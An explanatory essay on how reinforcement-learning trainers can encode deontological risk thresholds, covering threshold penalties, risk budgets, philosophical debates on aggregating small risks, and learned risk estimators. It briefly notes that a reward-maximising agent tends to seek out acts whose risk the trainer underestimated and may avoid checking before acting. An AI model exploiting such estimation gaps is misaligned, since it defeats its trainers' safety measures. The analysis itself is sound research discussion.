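Punishing risk teaches something different from punishing harm when the risk penalty depends on a threshold. Suppose an agent may take a 0.9% risk of killing for a benefit of 1, but may not take a 1.1% risk for a benefit of 1,000. A penalty of $\lambda$ for killing permits the first only if $\lambda$ is below about 111 and prevents the second only if $\lambda$ is above about 90,900, so no single value of $\lambda$ does both.

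The trainer could still imitate the threshold by varying the penalty for harm from act to act. To match a deduction of $M$ for every trip on a route with a 2% risk, the trainer would deduct $50M$ after each injury on that route and nothing after an injury on a route with a 0.9% risk. These penalties look absurd as a measure of harm, since the injuries are equally bad. The trainer would also need to know each route's risk in advance, which removes the main convenience of punishing harm.

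*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a reward *modal* if it depends on what could happen in the environment as well as on what does happen. A theorem in the paper shows that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that one ordinary reward could replace it everywhere. A proportional risk penalty is vacuous because the outcome penalty matches it in every environment. A thresholded penalty generally isn't, so the trainer has to know the risks and recalculate the penalty whenever they change.

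The equality also fails if the trainer's estimate of the risk is wrong. If the trainer believes the short route has a 0.5% chance of injuring someone, the risk penalty is only 1 per trip, the route appears to earn 9, and the robot takes it. Under an outcome penalty, the penalties for actual injuries would eventually correct the mistake.

Sometimes, however, a mismatch is useful. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that trains in a simulator and then works in the real world. If accidents are too rare in the simulator, an agent that has learned only to avoid accidents may be reckless outside it, so they suggest telling the agent to avoid risky states instead of unsafe ones. One of their formulas subtracts from the reward a measure of how quickly the agent could reach an unsafe state if it tried. With a discount factor of 0.7, and if reaching the unsafe state ends the task, the penalty is 1 for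 a state one step from danger, 0.7 for a state two steps away, and 0.24 for a state five steps away. Unlike the probability of violation, this measure penalises an agent for being near a cliff even if it never walks towards the edge. They leave building and testing the method to others.

Delay has a similar effect, because the proof assumed that a violation shows up at the same step as the act that caused it. If the harm appears 100 steps later and $\gamma$ is 0.99, an outcome penalty counts for 37% of its nominal size when the agent decides, while a risk penalty counts in full. The equality also fails if the penalty depends on how much risk the agent has already taken, or if a rule ranks duties strictly above everything else.

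### How large a penalty has to be

A trainer who wants a threshold that no benefit can override might forbid every act above it and deduct a fixed amount $M$ for each forbidden act. How large $M$ must be depends on what the agent could gain. Suppose all other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and every state offers at least one permitted act.

The best that can follow a forbidden act is the highest reward now and at every later step, which comes to $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - M$. The worst that can follow from complying now and ever after is the lowest reward at every step, or $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Complying is therefore always better if

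$$M > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, any $M$ above 100 is enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, $M$ has to be above 1,000, because future rewards are discounted less.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for control systems whose designers penalise failure. They show that some finite penalty always makes the optimal behaviour safe, and that a larger one does no harm to optimality, but that the smallest penalty that would work is often impossible to compute. The formula above avoids that problem by using the worst case, so its penalty is usually larger than necessary. For the delivery robot, whose routes earn 8 and 10, it gives a deduction of more than 200, although anything over 2 would be enough because one trip has no effect on the next.

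An outcome penalty can also keep the agent from crossing the risk threshold, but it discourages permitted risks too. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the trainer has to deduct more than 1 million for each violation to deter every act above the threshold in the worst case. A permitted risk of 1 in 20,000 then lowers the agent's expected return by about 50, which is half of the maximum possible return.

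The bound depends on both of its assumptions. If every act available in some state is forbidden, as in the car with failing brakes, the agent incurs the penalty $M$ there whatever it does. It may then commit one forbidden act early to avoid a situation in which it would have to commit several.

If benefits have no upper limit, some benefit outweighs any finite penalty $M$, which is why Barrington says that a finite disvalue cannot make a duty absolute. Capping the rewards would let a large enough finite penalty outweigh any benefit, but it would also cause the problem that capped benefits cause in Carbon Car. Alternatively, if complying never earns a negative return, the trainer can end the episode at a forbidden act and give a reward of −1 *in place of* whatever the act would have earned, so that the agent receives none of the act's benefit, however large.

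### Ronnie's revolver

Thresholds have a stranger effect on how an agent decides. Barrington illustrates it with Ronnie, who must never kill but has no duty to rescue anyone. He is pointing a revolver at a woman, Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is lined up to fire, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber, and not pulling it does nothing.

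Barrington gives no figures for the outcomes, so suppose that each death counts as −1, a fright counts as −0.001, and 1,000 other people are in danger. Ronnie may take up to a 5% risk of killing someone, and a trainer deducts 2,000 for any higher risk.

| What Ronnie knows | Risk of killing | Pull | Don't pull | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that one of 100 chambers is loaded | 1% | −0.011 | −10 | pull |
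| Chamber 1 is loaded | 100% | −2,001 | −1,000 | don't pull |
| Some other chamber is loaded | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | don't pull |

So Ronnie should hold his fire if he knows that chamber 1 is loaded, and also if he knows that it isn't, but he should pull the trigger if he doesn't know. This violates the Sure Thing Principle, which Leonard Savage made part of the foundations of decision theory. The principle is that if you ought to do something given that $E$ is true, and ought to do it given that $E$ is false, then you ought to do it.

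An agent that maximises the expected value of outcomes cannot behave like this. To hold his fire in the second row, Ronnie would have to count killing Amber as worse than the many deaths. To hold his fire in the third, he would have to count a fright as worse than nothing happening. Pulling the trigger would then be worse in both cases, and so worse on average whatever the probability of each.

The agent in the table does maximise expected *reward* in every row, but that reward measures something other than the value of the outcome. The trainer deducts 2,000 for killing Amber if Ronnie knew that he would, and nothing for the same death if he had only a 1% chance of causing it. This is still an ordinary reward function, provided that the state includes what the agent knows. Barrington relies on this when answering the argument that training would turn an absolutist agent into a maximiser of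 expected value. That argument assumes that the reward depends only on the value of outcomes, whereas under a risk-sensitive reward killing never increases the agent's expected reward.

Rewarding the agent in this way can discourage it from checking before it acts. If Ronnie could open the revolver and look, a reward maximiser in Ronnie's place would choose not to. After looking, it would never fire and would score −10 on average, whereas without looking it would score −0.011. To encourage checking, a trainer would also have to penalise avoidable ignorance.

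In a related case from the thesis, two acts share part of their risk. A killing has a duty value of −100 and the threshold is −5, so the agent may accept a risk of killing of up to 5%. Act A has a 94% chance of a good outcome, a 4% chance of a bad one and a 2% chance of killing someone. Act B has the same chance of the good outcome but a 6% chance of killing, so the agent must choose A. Both acts kill in the same 2% of cases. If the agent learns that it is not in one of those cases, B's risk falls to 4.1% and B becomes permissible. The agent should then switch to B if the bad outcome is worse than a killing. This violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which of them is better.

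Barrington defends both violations. If duties forbid only large risks, the agent has to know the whole risk before it can judge an act, including the part that every option shares. Barrington changes the revolver example so that many people are at risk only if chamber 67 is loaded, while pulling the trigger still kills Amber only if chamber 1 is loaded. Pulling the trigger now seems reasonable, since it replaces a 1% chance of many deaths with a 1% chance of one. The probabilities are the same as before, and it is hard to see why it should matter which chamber the other deaths depend on. Barrington still concedes that the original verdict looks odd, because Ronnie knows that a fully informed adviser would tell him not to pull the trigger.

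Now suppose 99 of the 100 chambers are loaded, so pulling the trigger is plainly forbidden, and Ronnie decides to toss ten coins and pull it only if they all land heads. The chance that he kills Amber is now about 1 in 1,000, which a large enough benefit could justify. Barrington admits that this goes against the spirit of absolutism. A trainer can block the simplest version by reassessing the risk after the coins land, when pulling the trigger is again 99% likely to kill. But if the agent hands the revolver to a machine that tosses the coins and fires only if they all land heads, the agent performs a single act with a low risk.

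### Which goals a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually works with one number per step, which depends only on the current state and act. The *reward hypothesis*, due to Richard Sutton, holds that maximising the expected sum of such a number can capture any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when this is true, and wrote out the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check it. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of gambles between histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

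- it compares every pair of gambles;
- it contains no cycles;
- it satisfies Independence;
- it satisfies Continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- adding the same step to the start of two histories changes the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which plays the part of the discount factor.

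A limit on average risk fails the third condition, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained Markov decision processes. Suppose the limit is 1%. Plan A carries a 1% risk and earns 5, and plan B carries a 1.5% risk and earns 10, so A is preferred because B is over the limit. Now suppose the agent flips a coin, follows the plan on heads, and stays at home on tails, which earns nothing and carries no risk. This halves the risks to 0.5% and 0.75%, so both options are within the limit, and B is now preferred because it earns 5 on average against 2.5 for A.

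Thresholds also conflict with Continuity in this form, although Barrington thinks Filtered Maximization satisfies it. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of killing, and a good outcome is worth 10, a killing −100 and doing nothing 0. A gamble with a 5% chance of killing has an expected value of 4.5, so it beats doing nothing, but the limit forbids any gamble with a higher chance. The gamble and doing nothing would be equally good at a 9.1% chance, which is over the limit.

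If a goal fails Continuity but satisfies the other standard axioms, a list of numbers can represent it in place of a single number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that such preferences amount to a lexicographic ordering of several expected scores. They show that two scores are necessary when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer path, but goes for the reward from a state where both paths are equally safe. To choose this way, it needs to know both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. Hausner's theorem still requires Independence, though, so no list of scores for outcomes, however long, can reproduce the choices of Filtered Maximization.

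Skalse and Abate prove that one reward can replace several only if the designer's ranking of policies corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express a strict priority ordering or the instruction to maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) cite limits on scalar rewards as a reason to keep an agent's mission separate from its duties. In their method, the reward covers the mission and a logical formula states the duty, for example that the agent must reach its goal and avoid a pit with a probability of at least 0.5.

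These results are consistent with the finite bound on $M$. The bound ensures that the *best* policy commits no forbidden acts, and Skalse and Abate agree that for any fixed rule of the form "in this state, do that", some reward makes following it optimal. Their theorem is about ranking *all* policies. Let $M$ be 101, and compare a policy that always complies and earns 49 with one that earns 50 and commits a single forbidden act in one run out of a thousand. The second scores about 49.9, so it ranks higher. Raising $M$ only makes the tolerated lapses rarer. Skalse and Abate think the full ranking is what counts, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the choice is among imperfect ones.

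Rewarding or penalising single decisions cannot teach some duties, even if training finds the best policy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that may go in any direction so long as it always goes in the same one. A duty of fairness can have the same structure. Suppose a loan officer may apply a strict or a lenient standard but must treat two groups of applicants alike. Any reward that makes both consistent policies optimal must make strictness and leniency equally good for each group, so being strict with one group and lenient with the other is also optimal. The breach is in the combination of decisions, so no single decision carries a risk that the trainer could penalise. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a given environment or reports that none exists.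 They tried it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tested, they found some sets that no reward could express.

Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, any two rewards that rank all possible histories in the same order differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A trainer therefore can't find a reward for the current state and act whose total equals, for example, minus the square of the accumulated risk, which would penalise each further risk more than the last.

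An ordinary reward may not be enough to penalise accumulated risk if the agent's state doesn't record what has already happened. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If its designer cares enough about keeping the total steady, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, but it can't do this if its state doesn't record the first result. Once the state includes that result, an ordinary reward is enough. Risk can be handled the same way if the state records how much the agent has already taken.

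## How should small risks be added up over time?

An agent can keep every act below a risk threshold and still become almost certain to breach a duty if it acts often enough. A trainer can prevent this by limiting the agent's accumulated risk. But then what the agent may do today depends on the risks it took last week, and several philosophers think past risks shouldn't affect what is permissible now.

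Huemer illustrates the problem with two errands. Suppose no amount of good can justify a risk of killing someone that is greater than 1 in 10,000, and each errand carries a risk of 0.9 in 10,000. Each does enough good to justify its own risk, whether or not the agent runs the other. But running both carries a risk of about 1.8 in 10,000, which is over the threshold. So the agent may run the first errand and may run the second, but may not run both.

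This breaks a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The principle doesn't cover acts that interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. She may cut either wire only if she leaves the other alone, so the principle doesn't apply to her. The errands are an exception to the principle because neither makes the other more dangerous.

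### Splitting a killing into pieces

The same gap underlies Barrington's case, in which a killing is split into $n$ acts that each have a 1 in $n$ chance of killing. With 100 independent acts, the chance of at least one death is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, but the expected number of deaths is still one.

In Barrington's thesis, a killing counts as −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, so no benefit can justify a certain killing. But if the agent splits the killing into 10,000 acts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing, every act just passes the filter, and any benefit worth more than 1,000 justifies it. The agent may then follow a course that kills one person on average in return for benefits worth slightly over 10 million in total, even though the duty not to kill was supposed to be absolute.

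Barrington proposes a stricter test for an agent that has already taken risks. Under the rule in *Absolutist AI*, this means finer rounding. Barrington gives no formula, but one could subtract the total weight of past risks from 1,000 and set the rounding step to twice the remainder. The step starts at 2,000, so any act that scores above −1,000 rounds to zero. Once the agent has taken risks with a total weight of 600, the step is 800, and only acts that score above −400 round to zero. As the remainder approaches zero, the rule turns into lexicographic ordering, under which Gary stays at home and starves.

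### Ways of keeping count

The simplest rule limits the risk of each act separately and keeps no total. Philosophers' examples usually make it obvious what counts as one act, but a reinforcement-learning agent acts once per time step, and the designer decides how long a step is. Suppose a driverless car makes one decision per second, and each decision is allowed a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of killing someone. In an hour the car makes 3,600 decisions and could have a 30% chance of doing so. If the designer halves the time step, the same limit permits twice as many of these risks, whereas a limit on total risk permits the same amount however long the steps are.

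There are three obvious totals. If $p_i$ is the risk of the $i$-th act, judged when the agent acts, they are

$$\sum_i p_i \qquad\quad 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) \qquad\quad \sum_i \gamma^i p_i$$

The simple sum on the left gives the expected number of violations. The middle formula gives the chance of at least one violation, provided that each $p_i$ is the risk given that no violation has happened yet. The sum on the right discounts later risks. For acts that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk, with a discount factor of 0.99, they compare like this:

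| Number of acts | Simple sum | Chance of at least one violation | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.01 |

The simple sum and the chance of at least one violation are nearly equal while the total is small, but they diverge as it grows. Once 100,000 acts have made at least one violation almost certain, another act with a 50% chance of killing raises that chance by only about 0.002 percentage points, so a penalty based on it would hardly discourage the act. The simple sum suits a duty not to kill, because each death is a further violation, while the chance of at least one violation suits a duty that an agent can breach only once, such as a duty to keep a particular secret.

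Ronnie's revolver shows why the risks have to be up to date. If Ronnie spins the cylinder before every pull, each pull has a 1% chance of killing someone, and 100 pulls together have a 63% chance. If he doesn't spin it, the risk rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99 and so on, and the last pull is certain to kill if none of the others has. A limit of 5% per pull would then allow 81 pulls, which together have an 81% chance of killing someone.

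Discounting is the least suitable method for duties. The discounted sum in the table never exceeds 1%, so an agent with a limit of 1% could keep taking these risks forever and would almost certainly kill someone eventually. A violation 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% as much as one now, so the agent would accept about 150 violations then to avoid one now. The agent can also get around a limit by delaying a risk. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the discounted total, a 1 in 100 risk is too high today but acceptable if planned for 230 steps later.

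### Carrying a budget from step to step

A risk budget is the most accumulated risk an agent may take over a stated period. The trainer adds the remaining budget $k_t$ to the state:

1. At the start of the period, the trainer sets $k_0$ to the full budget.
2. At each step, the agent observes both the ordinary state $s_t$ and the remaining budget $k_t$.
3. It may choose any act whose risk $\rho(s_t, a_t)$ is no greater than $k_t$.
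4. Whether or not anything goes wrong, the budget then falls to $k_{t+1} = k_t - \rho(s_t, a_t)$.

The value of an act now depends on the budget it leaves behind:

$$Q(s, k, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[r + \gamma V(s',\, k - \rho(s,a))\right]$$

A trainer who wants to limit the chance of at least one violation to $B$ can use the same procedure, starting with $-\ln(1-B)$ and deducting $-\ln(1-p)$ for each act with risk $p$.

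The delivery robot shows what an agent can learn from this. Its short route carries a 2% risk of injuring a pedestrian and normally earns 2 more reward than the long route, which is safe. Suppose there is an urgent delivery on half of all days, for which the short route earns 20 more. The robot makes one trip a day for three days with a risk budget of 2%, so it can take the short route only once.

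On the last day, an unspent budget is worth 11, the average of 20 and 2. On the second day, the robot should spend the budget if the delivery is urgent, for a gain of 20, and otherwise keep it for the last day. The budget is therefore worth 15.5 at the start of the second day, the average of 20 and 11. If the first delivery isn't urgent, the robot should take the long route, because spending the budget would gain only 2. If the limit applied only to each trip separately, the robot would have no reason to take the long route.

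On the last day, though, the robot takes the short route even for an ordinary delivery, because it can't use the budget afterwards. A budget alone lets the agent take risks without penalty, up to the limit. The trainer can correct this by also deducting a sliding-scale penalty, as in Filtered Maximization. With $\lambda = 200$, the penalty for the 2% risk is 4, so the robot takes the risk for an urgent delivery but not for a gain of 2.

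A budget can also track what happened instead of what the agent risked. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose gains add to a budget and whose losses reduce it, and who must stop when it reaches zero. This budget is also part of the agent's state, but luck affects it. If the robot happens to injure nobody in 34 trips on the short route, a budget that only injuries reduce is still full, while a risk budget has recorded 0.68 expected injuries.

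### When the budget runs out

If an agent is forbidden to take any further risk once its budget is empty, it may have no permitted act left. A driverless car that uses up its budget on a motorway still has to pull over, which also carries some risk. The designer could reserve enough of the budget for a safe stop, but would have to know in advance how risky stopping will be.

An agent may instead become reckless if running out of budget limits how much more it can lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an assistant that will lose its user when the user's accumulated satisfaction reaches zero. It has three options:

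| Response | Possible results | Average | Average with 10 left and one round to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average, and the assistant chooses it when the user is satisfied enough. In the last column, it can lose no more than the 10 it has left, so it prefers the answer that might lose 100. With the same low budget but many rounds to go, it is cautious and asks for more detail, because losing the user would also mean losing all the later rewards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that both effects occur more generally.

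Increasing the penalty for the worst result doesn't help near the end, since the assistant would never incur it. The trainer can change the assistant's choice only by making the safe option more attractive, for example by raising the reward for asking for more detail.

Rewards don't replenish a risk budget, so these results don't carry over directly. But a trainer could create the same incentive by ending the episode when the budget runs out, or by deducting a fixed amount for exceeding it. If the remaining budget allows only a 1% risk, a fixed deduction penalises a 50% risk of killing no more than a 2% risk. To avoid this, the trainer can make the deduction grow with the excess and let the episode continue, so that later risks still count.

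### Should a risk that did no harm still count?

A budget counts past risks against an agent even if nothing went wrong. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that this is a mistake when the risks are independent. Suppose you leave the house on Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on. In Dougherty's view, whether you should go back depends only on that day's risk and inconvenience, and how often you have taken the chance before affects neither.

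Earlier acts matter if they raise the present risk. Dougherty imagines a small lifeboat with a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking with one child on board. The chance doubles with each further child. If the highest acceptable risk is 1 in 30 million, two children may board, but a third would raise the risk to 1 in 25 million. This case doesn't need a running total, because the risk of letting the third child board is too high by itself.

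Under a proportional risk penalty, past risks make no difference to the best next act, as Dougherty recommends, because each unit of risk reduces the reward by the same amount whenever the agent takes it. The agent also gains nothing by splitting a killing into several smaller risks, since their penalties add up to the penalty for the whole. Past risks affect its choice only if the trainer penalises each further risk more heavily or sets a limit on the total. A designer who wants an absolute limit on a series of acts therefore has to count past risks.

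Dougherty describes what can happen without a limit of this kind. Someone has swallowed poison, and you can bring one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save the victim's life but leaves a headache. The chancy one cures the headache as well, but has a 1 in a billion chance of doing nothing. Most people would allow you to bring the chancy one. If past choices don't matter, you may bring it every time, and over a long enough series about one victim in every billion will die so that the others can avoid headaches. Yet most people also think you shouldn't let one person die to cure a billion headaches. Dougherty argues these judgements are inconsistent, but doesn't say which to give up.

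*Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (2017) replies that the argument confuses the claim that you may bring the chancy antidote to any one victim with the claim that you may bring it to all of them. The second doesn't follow from the first. The article compares this to firing a gun with a 25% chance of causing serious harm. Firing at two people raises the chance of seriously harming at least one to 44%, which may be too high even if 25% was acceptable. On this view, it makes sense to limit a series of acts even though each would be permissible alone. The agent still has to decide which acts to give up. With a budget, it can keep the most valuable acts if it plans ahead, as the delivery robot does.

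Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends thresholds for single choices but rejects a limit on a whole series of choices. The defence relies on *stochastic dominance*, where one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you have a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, while keeping a promise counts as plus infinity and breaking one as minus infinity.

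If there is a 50% chance that you promised to paint, painting is equally likely to bring plus infinity or 5, while the game is equally likely to bring 20 or minus infinity. Painting dominates, so you should paint. If the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of bringing at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of one half therefore follows from the comparison, and nobody has to choose it. Tarsney admits that this threshold seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter rules.

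Tarsney applies this test only to single choices, and holds that a series is permissible if every choice in it is. This has an awkward consequence in an example from Jackson and Smith, in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A sniper may shoot a deliberate killer but not an innocent person, and each skier's chance of being innocent is just below the threshold. On Tarsney's view, the sniper may shoot both, even with one bullet, because shooting each skier is a separate choice. But if the only possible shot would hit both skiers, there is one choice, the combined risk is over the threshold, and the sniper must let twenty people die.

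Tarsney finds this extremely counterintuitive but thinks that the alternatives, such as a lifetime "moral risk budget", are worse. If an agent takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person 1,000 times in her life, saving ten people each time, she is 99.996% likely to kill at least one innocent person. A budget would stop her long before that, but it would also forbid her a risk that someone else may still take, only because of what she did earlier in life.

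This objection is weaker for a trained agent. A designer chooses the whole policy at once and is responsible for all its results, so the designer can reasonably care about the total risk. Even so, people who need help after the budget has run out would go without it for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, also thinks it can be right to begin a long series of small risks that will eventually contribute to somebody's death, provided that each risk is low enough and the overall benefit is high enough. In a large population, examples include driving to the shops for popcorn, taking painkillers with rare side effects before driving, and planting trees beside roads because they look nice. Lazar's view considers both people's prospects beforehand and how things turn out for them. A fixed budget doesn't fit this view because it ignores how much good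 the series does. A budget that grew with the distance driven would fit better, although it would place no limit on the total.

Budgets for harm that has already happened face a related objection. Fabre and Moellendorf, who write about the ethics of war, think a war can justify only a fixed amount of sacrifice, after which no more is permissible. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, describes a killer who will kill a victim unless you flip a coin, which may lead to another death. A fixed limit would forbid you to flip again if the first flip came up tails, which Lazar considers too severe.

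### Whose risks count, and for how long?

A limit on total risk becomes harder to defend when many agents take risks. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the chance of innocence must be below 1 in 100,000, which seems more than cautious enough. But if every conviction carried a risk close to that, the courts would have to close after about 1,000 convictions to keep the total risk within 1%. At that rate, courts would punish about ten innocent people in a million convictions.

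Counting each person's risks separately has odd results too. One jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted somebody who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Similarly, if every robot in a company's delivery fleet has its own risk budget, the company can increase the total risk by buying more robots. If the robots share one budget, a few of them can use up what the others need.

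A designer could instead keep a separate total for each person at risk, so that nobody faces more than, say, a 10% chance of being wrongfully killed. Huemer tests this rule on a soldier who can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. The soldier could also end it by having a computer fire a missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, and kill its million inhabitants. The rule forbids the shot but permits the missile, because each person in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

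*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) makes a similar objection with a lottery that will choose 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or one Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Someone who looks only at each person's own risk might save the Californian, because each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Francis considers this plainly wrong. Francis also argues for removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers die instead of saving 100 Texans from certain death. Removing the risk to the New Yorkers prevents 800 expected deaths, while saving the Texans prevents 100. The simple sum reflects this difference if it counts every death, but the chance of at least one death does not, because it is only 1 in 10,000 for the New Yorkers and certain for the Texans.

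Adding up risks across people can also forbid too much. Francis describes a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and gives each a one in a million chance of dying. About 100 children would die, and at least one death is practically certain. If the disease is bad enough, vaccinating everyone still seems right, because it improves every child's prospects. A budget that counts only the risk of killing would forbid the programme.

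The designer also has to decide when the risk budget resets. If it resets every month, an agent can spend one full budget on the last day of January and another on the first of February. A limit on the previous 30 days prevents this, but the state must then record when the agent took each risk. Either way, the limit covers only the chosen period, so an agent that uses a budget of 1% every month has about a 70% chance of at least one violation in ten years. A lifetime budget would limit the total risk, but the agent might use it up and become useless long before it would otherwise need replacing.

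### One risk now or several later?

An agent that minimises its total risk will sometimes take a risk now to avoid a larger total risk later. If the delivery robot's brakes are wearing out, it might accept a 1% risk of injuring someone on the way to the garage to avoid an extra 0.1% on each of its next 50 trips, which adds up to 5%. This seems sensible, but an agent following the same rule would also kill one person now if that would stop it from killing five people later.

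Tarsney thinks that duties forbid committing one violation to avoid committing several others, so you may not tell one lie even to avoid telling five equally bad lies yourself. A penalty on the undiscounted total gets this wrong, because it trades violations one for one. Discounting at 0.99 per step would make the agent refuse to kill one person now to avoid killing five people 500 steps later, but only because the later deaths would add almost nothing to the penalty.

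A trainer could follow Tarsney's rule by judging each act only on its immediate risk. The robot would then have no duty-based reason to visit the garage, and might keep driving until its brakes failed and every option was too risky. A compromise is to rule out acts whose immediate risk is too high, then choose among the rest partly by how much risk they lead to later. The robot could then go to the garage if a 1% risk was within the limit, but an agent still could not kill one person to avoid killing five.

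Filtered Maximization could work like this, but Barrington does not say whether an act's duty value includes violations the agent will commit later. If it does, killing one person now scores −10 million and letting the five later killings happen scores −50 million. Both are far below the threshold, so the filter removes both and leaves the agent no permitted act.

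## How does the trainer know how risky an act was?

The trainer usually has to estimate how risky an act was, because the outcome doesn't reveal the risk. A patient who survives the painkiller looks the same whether the chance of death was 50% or one in a million. As Barrington points out, somebody has to learn the probabilities before the agent can learn anything from a risk penalty. The trainer can simulate the act many times, train a network to predict violations, or rely on human judgement. These methods work fairly well for common accidents and much less well for rare ones. An agent that maximises reward also tends to find the acts whose risk the trainer has underestimated.

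### Counting violations in simulation

The simplest estimate is a count. The trainer puts a simulated agent in the same state $N$ times, has it perform the same act each time, and divides the number of violations by $N$. If the true risk is $p$, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The delivery robot's short route has a 2% risk of injuring someone. Estimating that risk from 1,000 simulated trips gives a typical error of 0.44 percentage points, and halving the error takes four times as many trips. The estimate also depends on how accurate the simulator is, and Barrington expects every simulator to leave out something that matters in the real world.

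The trainer must also decide what counts as a violation. Most methods label individual states as safe or unsafe. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) labels whole runs or parts of runs instead, because some violations can be detected only from a sequence of states. For example, a single state can't show whether a car's average speed over a stretch of road exceeded a limit.

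### Learning to predict violations

A robot that acts ten times a second can't wait for 1,000 simulations before each act, so it can instead use a learned risk function, a network that predicts the chance of a violation from a state and an act.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) gave an early method for learning risk in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They mark some states as error states, which end the run, and define risk as the probability of ever reaching one. This probability equals the average of a signal that is 1 when a run ends in an error and 0 otherwise, so an agent can learn risk the same way it learns expected reward, while keeping the two separate. In a chemical plant, for instance, the reward is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to use the same number to account for an explosion that could kill people. They also point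 out that if errors are simply given a large negative reward, the designer doesn't know how likely they are.

Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the chance of at least one violation from now on, if the agent performs act $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. It equals the risk now, plus the chance of no violation now times the expected later risk:

$$F_\pi(s,a) = \rho(s,a) + \bigl(1-\rho(s,a)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_\pi(s',a')\right]$$

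The average on the right covers the next states and acts that can follow if no violation has happened yet. If an act carries a 1% risk and leads to a state with a 5% later risk, the total is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or 5.95%. In training, the trainer knows only whether a violation happened, so it uses 0 or 1 in place of $\rho$ and the network's current estimate in place of the later risk. Over many runs, violations raise the estimates for the acts that led to them.

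Geibel and Wysotzki tested this on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time. A policy that ignored risk earned an average of 0.46, but from two squares its risk of reaching an error state exceeded the 13% limit. The safest policy kept every ordinary square within the limit and earned 0.442. Their algorithm started from the safest policy and increased the weight on reward as far as the limit allowed.

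They also controlled the outflow of a tank whose level had to stay within a range. The reward depended only on how close the outflow was to a target, so a policy that always chose the target earned a perfect reward every time, even if the level left its range. This policy therefore had no risk according to methods that measure risk by how much the reward varies. With a 10% permitted risk of leaving the range, the learned controller's squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method based on a mathematical model of the tank.

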